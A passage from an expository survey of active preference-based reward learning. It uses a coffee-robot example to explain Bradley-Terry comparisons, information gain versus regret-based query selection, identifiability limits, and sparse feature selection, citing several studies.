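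The benefit does not appear in every study. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences between predictions to train world models, which are programs that predict what will happen next in an environment. It compared omitting tied pairs with counting them as half a vote for each side, using 10,000 labels in each of three simple puzzle environments. Including ties helped slightly in some cases and hurt slightly in others, and most differences were within the margin of error. The oracle that labeled the pairs declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly equal errors. With so many labels, a tie could also add less information than it would in a conversation of 20 or 30 questions.

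### Why the choice of questions cancels

A robot that picks each question in the light of earlier answers is collecting a very unrepresentative sample. One might expect it to overrate the laptop, say, if it keeps asking about the laptop. Bayes' rule needs no correction for this. The probability of everything that happened, given a candidate w, is a product with two factors for each turn:

P(question | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer | question, w)

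The robot chooses its question from what it has already seen, perhaps with some randomness. It can't see the true weights, so the left-hand factor is the same for every candidate and cancels when the robot rescales its beliefs to add up to one. The posterior is therefore the same as if the questions had been written in advance. Asking often about the laptop makes the robot more certain of the laptop's weight without making that weight any larger. The decision to stop asking also cancels if it depends only on the record.

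The cancellation fails when answers are missing for a reason related to the weights. Suppose a robot lets people skip questions, drops the skipped ones and fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the rest. If people skip when the options seem about equal, with δ = 1, the remaining answers make preferences look stronger than they are. A true reward difference of 1 appears as 1.43, and a difference of 4 appears as 4.96. The ratio between the strong and weak preferences shrinks from 4 to about 3.5, so neither rescaling the rewards nor collecting more data will remove the distortion.

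In practice, people tend to skip more often when the options are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The median tie rate was 21% among pairs of chatbots with nearly even records, and across all well-sampled pairs the rate fell as one chatbot's lead grew. Discarding the ties made the chatbots look easier to tell apart than they were.

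In simulations by Flanigan and Si, dropping undecided answers made the learner's estimates much less accurate. The learner estimated five weights from 100 questions, and its error was the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, which cannot exceed 2. When the simulated people were undecided fairly often, the error was 0.34 if the learner dropped the undecided answers and 0.014 if it used them. With a wider range of indecision, the errors were 0.62 and 0.012. Forcing a choice gave an error of 0.16 in the milder case, even though the simulated people then followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The simulated people also reported their indecision faithfully, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may say they are undecided to avoid the effort of choosing.

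Selection also matters when whoever picks the pairs knows something about the reward that is not in the record. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses a common way of making comparisons for language models, in which the preferred response is the best of N candidates under a hidden reward, so that reward affects which responses end up in a pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the two responses are drawn independently, fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the logarithm of how much more common a response is among the winners than among the losers. If the winner is the best of N and the loser is an independent random draw, this equals (N − 1) ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of responses that are worse. With N = 4, the best possible response scores 2.08 more than the median one whether people prefer it slightly or overwhelmingly. The learner recovers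 a ranking, but the size of the score differences comes from N.

Finally, the answer must depend on the two options, not on why the robot chose them. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that already knows where to stack the dishes and wants to learn how high to carry them. Its most informative question compares a low motion that stacks the dishes with a high motion that doesn't. People who see this question conclude that the robot is still confused about stacking. In the paper's studies, people understood what the robot had learned no better from questions chosen only for information than from random ones.

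A person who has drawn that conclusion may pick the stacking motion to correct the robot, whatever they think about height. The probability of the answer then depends on what the person infers from the question, which the robot's formula doesn't include. Habibian and colleagues studied what people believe about the robot, so how often such beliefs distort answers remains open. Their remedy would help whether or not the distortion is common. They choose questions that are informative and also show what the robot knows, such as two motions that both stack the dishes but carry them at different heights. Robots that did this learned as quickly as those that chose questions only for how informative they were.

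### What comparisons cannot identify

Even with unlimited honest answers, comparisons determine only part of a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward as partially identified, meaning that the data determine differences in reward, and only where comparisons cover them. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method that adds information about how strong each preference is, has the same limits. If every comparison is between two poems or between two recipes, the data cannot put a poem and a recipe on one scale without assumptions about shared features.

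Limited attention also restricts what the learner can infer from an answer. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by an attention factor, β, which may change from question to question. The answers determine only the product, so a 55–45 split could mean a reward difference of 0.2 that people see clearly (β = 1) or a difference of 2 that they mostly overlook (β = 0.1). An "about equal" answer is ambiguous in the same way. The coffee robot example had similar confounding, but here the second unknown is in the person, and no choice of routes is certain to separate it from the reward difference.

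Low attention also increases the number of answers needed, even when the learner knows about it. To decide with 95% reliability which of two options is better when their rewards differ by 1, Xing's lower bound is 4 answers at full attention and 325 at a tenth of it. If attention varies between questions, the learner can reach the wrong ranking from answers that are mostly right. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, since B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If the learner had asked about B and C half as often as about each of the other pairs, the model would have ranked A first. The choice of questions can therefore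 affect the ranking when the model of the person is wrong, despite the argument that it cancels.

Xing looked for this pattern in Chatbot Arena votes. If a single score per chatbot explained the votes, the log odds would contain no cycles, so Xing tested whether the votes had more cyclic structure than chance would produce. Among 32 chatbots and about 15,000 votes, the cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise. The excess is statistically clear but small, and it does not show that attention was the cause, because pooling votes from different people on different prompts can also produce cycles.

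The learner can close some of these gaps by asking for something other than a comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the reward of each response as a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both. They can be determined if the learner also knows the probability that a response exceeds each of two fixed levels of quality. For the coffee robot, the learner would ask whether a route is acceptable and whether it is excellent, as well as which of two routes is better.

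Other preferences do not affect the answers to comparisons at all. Flanigan and Si imagine a rule that gives each of two goods to one of two people, one of whom is a relative of the respondent. The respondent cares almost entirely about each person getting one good, and very slightly about family. When asked who should get the first good, the respondent cannot apply the main principle without knowing who will get the second. If they weigh both possibilities equally, the principle gives no reason to choose either person, so the slight family preference decides the answer, and the same happens with the second good. The learner fits every answer perfectly but gives both goods to the relative, and no further comparison of this kind could reveal the mistake.

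## Learning the reward's weights versus learning what to do

Information gain, as defined so far, scores a question by how much the answer would reveal about the weights. But the person wants their coffee carried well, which may not require accurate weights, because quite different weights can lead to the same route.

### Different weights, same route

Suppose the coffee robot can reach the person by only two routes but can show any simulated route in its questions. The laptop stands at the front of the desk. The back route stays 4 units from the laptop and 3 from the person, and the front route stays 2 units from each. As before, distance from the laptop has weight 1, and distance from the person has weight 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the unknown weight is 0, the back route scores 4 and the front route scores 2. If it is 2, they score 10 and 6. The trade-off question still has an information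 gain of 0.16 bits, but the robot will take the back route whatever the person answers.

Now someone moves the laptop to the back of the desk, so that the back route passes 3 units from it and the front route passes 4 units from it. The front route is better by 1 if the weight is 0, and the back route is better by 1 if the weight is 2. A robot that has to guess loses half a unit of reward on average. After the trade-off question, it guesses right 73% of the time, and the average loss falls to 0.27. The 0.16 bits of information raise the average reward by 0.23 units when the laptop is at the back, but don't raise it when the laptop is at the front.

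Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, looked for the same effect in a driving simulator. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with a simulated user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many weight vectors produced nearly the same path.

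### Why a long list of features makes it worse

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that information gain treats every weight as equally important, even one that affects only a handful of trajectories. Suppose each question varies one feature by one unit, every weight starts with a variance of 1, and the robot's possible routes differ in only two features. Maximising information gain means asking about the most uncertain weight, so the robot works through the features in turn. In the bell-curve approximation, 24 questions leave each weight with a variance of 0.57 if there are 8 features, and 0.80 if there are 24. If the robot asked all 24 questions about the two features that distinguish its routes, the variances of their weights would fall to 0.25 however many features there were.

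The split can also be worse than even. Suppose the robot can show routes that differ by three units in their distance from an apple, but by only one unit in their distance from anything else. A question about the apple then has an information gain of 0.85 bits, compared with 0.16 bits for a question about the person, even if every route the robot can actually take passes the apple at the same distance.

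The robot also wastes questions on features that the person doesn't care about. Once the answers have narrowed such a feature's weight to a range where every value gives the same route, more questions about it only make the estimate more precise, which doesn't change what the robot does.

Wilde and colleagues compared two rules for choosing queries, one based on information gain and the other on regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. With four driving features, the rules led to equally good paths after ten questions. They then added features such as peak acceleration and minimum speed. Under information gain, the paths barely improved after six questions, while under the regret rule, three quarters of the runs were close to optimal after eight.

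In another task, a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights, 18 of them for areas that the user wanted it to seek out or avoid. It had at most 32 candidate paths between a given start and goal. Identifying one path out of 32 takes only five bits, and the regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five answers, although the learned weights were still poor. With information gain, the average path was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight answers. The simulated users had random weights and cared at least slightly about nearly every feature, so these experiments test how the methods handle many features more than how they handle irrelevant ones.

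### Treating equivalent rewards as one

Ellis and colleagues let the designer define when two reward functions are alike. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is larger the better two weight vectors agree on whatever matters for the task. Ideally the robot would pick questions that bring its candidates into agreement with the person's true reward, but it doesn't know that reward. Instead it draws two candidates independently from its own beliefs and treats one as the truth and the other as the guess:

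score of a question = Σₐ P(a) · average of f(w, w′) after answer a

Ellis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite the score in terms of the robot's current beliefs, so that, as with information gain, one set of samples serves for all the questions:

score = Σₐ [average of P(a | w) · P(a | w′) · f(w, w′)] / P(a)

For the coffee robot, let f be 1 if two candidates recommend the same route and 0 otherwise. With the laptop at the front, every pair of candidates agrees, so every question scores 1 and the robot has no reason to ask any. With the laptop at the back, two sampled candidates agree with probability 0.5 before a question and 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61 after the trade-off question. If f is instead the logarithm of a candidate's posterior probability, the rule reduces to information gain on the weights.

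Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. The first checks whether each reward function predicts the answers implied by the other on a set of test questions. The second compares the probabilities the two functions assign to a set of trajectories. The third uses EPIC, an existing distance between reward functions that ignores changes that don't affect the best behaviour. The test questions and trajectories should come from the setting where the robot will work, which may differ from the one where it asks its questions.

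All the experiments tested the learned reward in a new setting. In a synthetic task with 15 features, 10 had a different distribution in the new setting. In a feeding simulator, the robot learned where to hold a spoon with one model of arm, then had to apply the reward to another model. In a language task, the system learned a simulated reader's idea of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum, and the researchers tested it on a philosophy forum. Every version they tried beat information gain on the measures of agreement, by up to 85%.

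Matching f to the final measure usually worked best, but in the language task the version based on predicted answers also did best on the measure based on trajectory probabilities. All the users were simulated. Another weakness is that the method uses candidates as a stand-in for the truth, and they may agree with one another but all disagree with the person.

### Comparing the plans that might be best

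*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its approach with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can make only four moves, and two plans might be best. Both pick up a cherry and leave a pear behind, but one collects an apple and the other some corn, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

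To find such questions, the robot draws several reward functions from its posterior and works out the best policy for each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and its return, G, is the total reward that the robot expects from following it. From these plausible policies the robot selects the pair whose difference in return is most uncertain, and then asks the question that is most informative about that difference:

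π₁, π₂ = the pair that maximises the entropy of G(π) − G(π′)

question = the one that maximises the information gain about G(π₁) − G(π₂)

With a linear reward, the difference in return is w · v, where v is the difference between the two policies' expected features. In the bell-curve approximation its variance is vᵀΣv, and a question reduces that variance by

p(1 − p)(vᵀΣΔφ)² / (1 + p(1 − p) ΔφᵀΣΔφ)

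Suppose the coffee robot is unsure of three independent weights, for the laptop, the person and the apple, each with a variance of 1. With the laptop at the back, the back route is one unit farther from the person and one unit nearer to the laptop than the front route, so the difference in return between the routes has a variance of 2. The trade-off question reduces that variance by 0.67, and a question about the person alone reduces it by 0.2. A question about the apple alone does not reduce it, however much the two options differ.

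The largest gains came in simulations where a swimming or four-legged robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, the swimmer's regret was 2.4 with this method, 13.3 with information gain on the reward and 11.8 with random queries. The four-legged robot's regret was 2.2, 17.2 and 15, respectively. However, the simulated expert in these experiments rated clips instead of comparing them.

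The results were weaker with comparisons. In the driving simulator, the advantage over information gain was small. Across eight standard movement tasks with neural-network rewards and 1,400 comparisons each, the method was better on average but did worse than random queries in a few. It also has to repeatedly find the best policies for sampled rewards, and a run in the corridor tasks took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

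### Bounding the worst loss

A more cautious learner can ignore probabilities and ask how much it could lose by acting now. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define this in three stages. For a linear reward, let W be the set of weight vectors that the answers have not ruled out, and let x and y be options the robot could choose:

regret of x under w = max over y of w · φ(y) − w · φ(x)

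maximum regret of x = max over w in W of the regret of x under w

minimax regret = min over x of the maximum regret of x

The regret of an option x under weights w is the reward lost by choosing x instead of the best option if w is correct. The maximum regret of x is its largest regret over all w in W, and the robot chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. If this smallest value, the minimax regret, is δ, no other option can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever weights in W are correct.

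Suppose the laptop is at the back, the person's weight could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and a middle route has become available.

| Route | Distance from laptop | Distance from person | Reward if the weight is 0 | Reward if the weight is 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Middle | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 0.4 |

The robot takes the middle route. If a loss of 0.4 is acceptable, the robot can stop asking questions without learning the weight. Regan and Boutilier contrast this approach with maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case reward. Every route scores lowest when the weight is 0, so maximin picks the front route, which loses one unit if the weight is 2.

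The learner chooses questions whose answers would reduce the minimax regret. *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) found several strategies that did this with few questions. Regan and Boutilier extended the idea to policies. They asked whether a particular reward exceeds a given level, and found good policies while most of the reward function was still known only imprecisely. The same criterion can guide questions about features whose definition is unknown.

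The guarantee depends on W containing the true weights. If the robot treats each answer as a hard constraint, one mistaken answer can exclude them. Wilde and colleagues avoid this by weighting regret by probability, at the cost of the guarantee. They take pairs of candidate weights, find the best path for each, and show the person the two paths for which

P(w) · P(w′) · [regret of w's path under w′ + regret of w′'s path under w]

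is largest. Because each path is poor under the other's weights, the choice tends to be easy. In the driving simulation, the simulated user's chance of answering correctly averaged 94% with this rule and 84% with information gain.

### Stuck on one question

A learner that aims at behaviour can still waste questions if it measures the wrong uncertainty. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows this for learning from demonstrations, where the learner picks a starting point and an expert shows what to do from there. An earlier method, by Kweon and colleagues, picks the start from which the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a six-by-six grid with a "jail" square that no action can leave. All five actions there are equally good, so the expert chooses at random, and its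 actions remain as unpredictable as possible however many the learner sees. The method therefore requested every demonstration from the jail square and learned nothing useful. Two methods based on information gain, one aimed at the reward and one at the policy, found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of the task.

The failure resembles volume removal's preference for identical options. Measuring information gain does not fully fix it, because the learner must also choose what the information is about. Bajgar and colleagues imagine a learner with a safe action worth 0 and two other actions, one worth +50 and the other −100. The learner does not know which is which, so it takes the safe action, since choosing between the other two at random is worth −25 on average. Its regret is certain to be 50, so asking which action is worth +50 gives no information about the size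 of that regret, although the answer would show the learner how to gain 50. They therefore measure information about whether each alternative action is better than the current choice by more than a tolerable amount.

### The case for learning the weights

A robot that has learned only which route to take has to start again when the routes change. With the laptop at the front, the coffee robot's minimax regret is zero before it asks any queries. If the laptop moves to the back and the robot's beliefs stay the same, either original route could result in a loss of 1.

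*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about rules for allocating donor hearts. The achievable outcomes change with the patients, the supply of organs and medical practice, so a regret bound for today's policies may not hold for next year's. Accurate weights carry over to any set of options. If the learned weights are within a distance ε of the true ones, the true reward of the option that scores best under them falls short of the best option's by at most ε times the length of the difference between the two options' feature vectors.

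They also show when the two aims coincide. Let û be the learned weights and u the true ones, both scaled to length 1, with no negative weights. If the options include every non-negative combination of features of length 1, the best option has the same direction as u, and the regret of acting on û is

1 − û · u = ½ |û − u|²

Learning the weights is therefore the same as minimising regret over a full range of options. It is also a demanding goal, because an error of 0.05 in the weights corresponds to a regret of only 0.00125.

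Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare the overall results of heart allocation policies on six measures, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and distance travelled. Participants answered about 40 questions each, and the learned weights predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions. In a simulation based on records from 2019, a policy optimised for the average weights achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But a rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain reached 92% without using the elicited weights. The study didn't test whether the weights would outperform a regret-based method after the available policies changed, so the argument that the weights transfer is mainly mathematical.

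Evidence from Wilde and colleagues seems to contradict this. They generated random estimates of simulated users' weights and checked how well errors in one driving scenario predicted errors in five others, where the other car started from a different position. The correlation was 0.92 for path error and only 0.28 for weight error. Nearly perfect weights did give the best path in every scenario, but a learner rarely gets that close in a few questions. The scenarios were also very similar. When the mobile robot received a new start and goal, neither error predicted its performance, because the new paths crossed different areas.

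The better aim therefore depends on how far future options will differ from present ones. If a robot will repeat one task in one place and can ask only a limited number of questions, it should ask about differences between the plans that might be best. Bajgar and colleagues found that aiming at the policy worked better than aiming at the reward in a grid with only two possible starting points, but the two worked about equally well when the learner could start anywhere. If the designer can list the likely settings, Ellis and colleagues' measure can cover them all, and Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their method. Learning the weights makes more sense when the options are hard to foresee, when several people's rewards have to be combined, or when the reward itself is the object of study.

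It also matters whether the learner can ask again. A coffee robot that skipped the question about the person while the laptop was at the front still gives each possible weight a probability of 50%, so when the laptop moves, it can work out that the question has become useful. This requires the robot to have kept its full posterior as well as the chosen route, and the user to be there to answer. Someone who fills in a survey about heart transplants may never be asked again, so the learner has to use that survey to learn even the weights that don't affect any current decision.

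## Finding the few features that matter among many candidates

Suppose the coffee robot's camera supplies a thousand measurements of each route, such as the distance from every object in the room and the tilt of the cup at every moment. These include everything the person cares about, but only ten affect their choices. If the robot tries to learn all thousand weights equally well, it will use nearly all its questions on features that don't matter. It can do much better by assuming that the reward is sparse, meaning that most of the weights are zero, even though it doesn't know which ones.

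### What sparsity saves

Yao and colleagues measure a learner's error by how well its estimated weights, ŵ, reproduce the reward differences in the n pairs that people compared:

error = (1/n) Σᵢ [(ŵ − w) · Δφᵢ]²

They then derive the smallest error of this kind that any method can guarantee, whatever the true weights are. With d features and no sparsity, it is of order d/n. If at most k weights are nonzero, it falls to order (k/n) log(d/k).

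For the coffee robot, d is 1,000 and k is 10, so k log(d/k) is about 46. Up to constants, the robot needs about 46 comparisons for every 1,000 it would need without sparsity. Adding another 1,000 irrelevant measurements would double the number of comparisons needed without sparsity, but would raise the 46 only to about 53.

The logarithm reflects how many sets of ten features can be chosen from a thousand. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets, and the natural logarithm of that number is 54, close to 46. In bits it is 78, and each answer carries at most one bit, so no robot could be sure of identifying an arbitrary set of ten in fewer than 78 questions. The 46 describes how the error scales, not how many questions are needed.

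The constants matter too. For a Bradley–Terry model in which the weight vector and every feature difference have length at most 1, the constants that Yao and colleagues give put their upper bound on the error below 1 only after about 59,000 comparisons. A robot that set every weight to zero would do that well without asking anything, because no reward difference can exceed 1. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, so the case for using sparse methods with a few dozen or a few hundred answers has to come from experiments.

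### A penalty that removes features

The method behind that bound fits a separate model to every possible set of ten features, which is hopeless with 2.6 × 10²³ sets. The practical substitute is the ℓ1-regularised estimator, which chooses the weights that minimise

−(average log-probability of the answers) + β (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The first part measures fit, and the second is a penalty of β for each unit of weight. If a feature's weight is zero, moving it slightly away from zero improves the fit at a rate equal to the absolute value of the average of (y − p)Δφⱼ, where y is 1 if the person picked A, p is the predicted chance of A, and Δφⱼ is the difference in that feature. The move also increases the penalty at rate β, so the weight stays at exactly zero if the fit improves more slowly than that. A penalty on the squares of the weights would shrink them without removing any, because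 the slope of that penalty is zero when a weight is zero.

With a thousand irrelevant features, a few will match the answers quite well by chance. Setting β in proportion to √(log d / n) makes it large enough to reject nearly all of these chance matches. The designer doesn't need to know k, and standard software can solve the problem efficiently.

Yao and colleagues prove two bounds on the error. The first holds for any set of pairs and is of order √(k log d / n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The second, of order k log d / n, shrinks faster and is close to the best possible, but it requires a restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, the comparisons must vary the relevant features in ways that changes in the other features cannot match or cancel. The desk where the person sits beside the laptop violates this condition because the distances to the person and the laptop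 always change together.

A stronger condition, which is easier to check, requires the features, suitably scaled, to be almost uncorrelated across the comparisons, with no correlation above 1/(32k), or 1/320 for the coffee robot. With fewer than about 100,000 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations above this limit, even if the features were truly independent. The estimator can work well without meeting this condition, but the proof then needs the weaker condition, which is hard to verify.

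In simulations with 100 features, the ℓ1 estimator beat ordinary maximum likelihood, by the widest margin when few features mattered or few comparisons were available. Yao and colleagues also trained reward models on human choices between language-model responses. Accuracy rose by 0.9% when they retrained the whole network and penalised only its last layer, and by at least 3% when they froze a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only a last layer with 2,048 inputs. The estimator kept about 4.5% of the weights after 800 comparisons from one dataset and 7.5% after 3,200.

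That is roughly 90 features and then 150, so the estimator was not converging on a fixed small set within this range. Sparsity helped prevent overfitting, whether or not people's preferences depended on so few of the network's features. In all these experiments, Yao and colleagues used random pairs or pairs from existing datasets rather than choosing queries actively, and their theory also takes the pairs as given.

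### Finding the right features

Predicting the answers to pairwise queries accurately doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the right features. If two features nearly always change together, either can predict the answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, prove when an ℓ1 penalty selects exactly the relevant features. The irrelevant features must not be too predictable from the relevant ones, and the smallest nonzero weight must exceed a threshold that falls as the number of comparisons grows. Their model also gives each item its own score, separate from the weighted features, and covers rankings of several items as well as pairs.

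The tests used 1,000 candidate features, of which 30 or 50 were relevant and equally weighted, and between about 4,900 and 60,000 simulated comparisons. The estimator almost never included an irrelevant feature, but it did miss relevant ones. The chance of finding every relevant feature rose sharply from near zero to near one as their common weight increased, and this rise happened at smaller weights when there were more comparisons. A robot using this method could therefore miss a mild but real preference.

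Liu and colleagues also applied the method to 1,114 horse races in Hong Kong, with 2,879 candidate features, such as recent form, carried weight and combinations of jockey and trainer. The sparse model picked the winner in 19.2% of test races, compared with 16.6% for a model with only a score for each horse and 16.2% for one that used every feature without a penalty. The features improved accuracy only when the penalty excluded most of them. As in Yao and colleagues' work, the comparisons were not chosen actively.

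### Which features, and how much

A learner that can choose its questions has two things to find out: which features matter, and how much. Write S for the set of features with nonzero weights. Information gain splits exactly into a part for each:

information about S = h(average of P(A | w)) − average of h(P(A | S))

information about the weights, given S = average of h(P(A | S)) − average of h(P(A | w))

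Here P(A | S) is the probability that the person picks A given which features matter, averaged over the possible weights of those features. The middle term cancels when the two parts are added, leaving the usual formula. Statisticians call this sum *total entropy* and use it to choose experiments when they are unsure of both the right model and its parameters. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) traces it to work by Borth in 1975.

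The split requires a prior that gives each weight some chance of being exactly zero. A bell-curve prior on each weight gives exactly zero a probability of zero, so the learner treats every feature as relevant and has nothing to learn about S.

Suppose the robot has eight candidate features and knows that exactly one has weight 2 and the rest have weight 0. Each feature is equally likely to be the one that matters, so the robot starts with three bits of uncertainty, all of it about S. The table gives the information gain for several pairs of options. Wherever the two options in a pair differ on a feature, they differ by one unit.

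| Features on which A is better | Features on which B is better | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.47 |

When only one of eight features matters, a pair that varies a single feature has a seven-in-eight chance of varying an irrelevant one, in which case the person picks at random. If the pair instead splits the features four against four, the person picks the option favoured by the relevant feature 88% of the time. The robot can't predict which option that is, and the answer gives nine times as much information as one about the single-feature pair. A pair in which A is better on all eight features gives no information, because the reward difference is 2 whichever feature matters.

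If the person picks A in the four-against-four pair, the probability of each feature on A's side rises from 12.5% to 22%, and that of each feature on B's side falls to 3%. The robot then splits both groups in half for the second question and again for the third. After three questions, whatever the answers, one feature has a probability of 68%. Three questions about three separate features can't raise any feature's probability above 25%.

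When only one of a thousand candidate features is relevant, a first query about a single feature would yield about 0.0005 bits of information, while a pair that split the candidates 500 against 500 would yield 0.47 bits.

The advantage shrinks when more features matter, because their effects can cancel. If two of the eight features have weight 2, they fall on opposite sides of a four-against-four pair more than half the time, which leaves the person indifferent. The four-against-four pair then yields 0.37 bits, compared with 0.09 bits for a pair that varies one feature.

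### When the direction is also unknown

Now suppose that one of the eight features matters, but its weight is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The four-against-four pair still yields 0.47 bits, but none of that information is about which feature matters, because a robot that doesn't know the sign considers A and B equally likely whichever feature it is. From the answer, the robot learns which sign each feature's weight probably has if that feature is the one that matters. For example, if the laptop is the feature that matters, the person probably wants the coffee farther from it.

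A second question can use those links. If the robot reverses half the features on each side, the answer still provides 0.47 bits in total, with 0.26 about which feature matters and 0.21 about the sign.

Choosing experiments solely to identify the right model is an old approach, which *A synthetic likelihood-based Laplace approximation for efficient design of biological processes* (2019) links to Box and Hill's work in 1967. When positive and negative weights are equally likely, a robot that scored questions only by what they revealed about S would have no basis for choosing its first comparison, because every option would score zero. Total entropy avoids this problem because it also includes what the answer reveals about the weights.

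Letting the person answer "about equal" also helps, because the chance of a tie doesn't depend on the sign. With the earlier threshold of δ = 1, a pair that varies four of the eight features immediately gives 0.05 bits of information about S.

However, valuing both kinds of information may not improve the final choice of features. *Knowing what to know* (2023) tested total entropy in simulated experiments that aimed to select the correct model, and found no consistent advantage. The simulations did not involve comparisons of robot behaviour, but they suggest that choosing questions with better scores does not necessarily lead to a better final answer.

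### Can people answer mixed pairs?

People are unlikely to want to answer a query that sets four features against four others. One route is farther from the laptop, slower, lower and steadier, while the other is better in four other ways. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person can weigh all eight differences as reliably as they could judge one.

One remedy is the query cost from Bıyık and colleagues that favours pairs dominated by a single feature. Its formula is

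cost = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

where ε is a base price for asking and the differences are absolute values. In the eight-feature example, the pair that varies one feature has a cost of ε − 1. In the four-against-four pair the two largest differences are equal, so the cost is ε. After subtracting the cost, the robot scores them at 1.05 − ε and 0.47 − ε and chooses the simpler pair, although it carries a ninth of the information.

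That result depends on the formula treating one unit of feature difference as worth one bit. If the designer valued it at less than 0.42 bits, the robot would choose the mixed pair. Bıyık and colleagues used this cost only in simulations, so their user studies don't show whether people find the pairs it favors easier.

Xing's attention factor, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, allows a rough estimate of how much harder the mixed pair would have to be before the simpler one was better. If the person attends fully to the pair that varies one feature, the mixed pair stays more informative until their attention to it falls to about 28%. A general loss of attention would therefore have to be severe to favor the simpler pair.

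Selective attention is more worrying. Someone who can't weigh eight differences may choose by the most visible one, even if they don't care about it much. The robot would then attribute the choice to the wrong features. Pairs that vary two or four features are a reasonable compromise, since they yield 0.12 or 0.24 bits and require much less mental arithmetic.

### How much can choosing the questions help?

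The eight-feature example resembles the game of twenty questions, in which each question depends on the earlier answers. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011) show that the intuition that a learner should first find the relevant features and then concentrate on them is wrong in general for a closely related problem.

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that choosing measurements adaptively reduces the worst-case error in estimating a sparse vector by at most a factor of log(d/k), where d is the number of entries and k is the number that are nonzero. For each measurement, the learner chooses a direction, of length at most 1, and receives the vector's component in that direction plus random noise. With 10 nonzero entries out of 1,000, the logarithmic factor is 4.6. If the learner could find the nonzero entries with half its measurements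 and use the other half on those entries alone, the error could fall about a further fiftyfold, but no strategy can achieve this for every sparse vector. In the hardest cases, the nonzero entries are just small enough that the learner has used up its measurements by the time it has found them.

When the nonzero entries are large, the learner can find them early, and choosing queries adaptively helps a great deal. This applies to the robot when the person has a few strong preferences, but its problem is harder when the person has many mild ones.

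The limit on length also explains much of the mixed pair's advantage. A pair that varies eight features by one unit each has a feature difference of length √8, compared with 1 for the pair that varies one feature. If both had length 1, the mixed pair would yield 0.085 bits instead of 0.47, and the single-feature pair would yield 0.05. A robot should vary many features at once if it can vary each by the full amount, but it gains much less from this if changing one feature limits how far it can change the others.

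Unlike these measurements, real comparisons give a choice instead of a number. *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise* (Zhang, Shen and Awasthi, 2020) gives a more encouraging result for choices. Its learner picks which examples a person should label and tries to learn a sparse rule that separates two classes. If each label is wrong with probability at most η, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant features and only with powers of the logarithms of d and of the accuracy required.

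The guarantee requires η to stay below one half, and the number of labels also grows with 1/(1 − 2η)⁴. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half as the options approach equal reward. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)⁴ is about 3 for a reward difference of 2 and about 160,000 for a difference of 0.1. The guarantee does not carry over to comparisons because the algorithm concentrates on examples close to its current dividing line, which here are pairs of options that seem about equally good.

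The coffee robot also can't vary its features freely, because it can only show differences between routes its arm can take. *Constrained adaptive sensing* (2015) points out that existing adaptive methods for sparse signals rely on the freedom to take any linear measurement, and that a learner restricted to an allowed set of measurements needs new algorithms. None of these results covers Bradley–Terry comparisons of real trajectories, so they don't establish how much actively choosing queries improves a sparse estimator.

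### When information gain loses to chance

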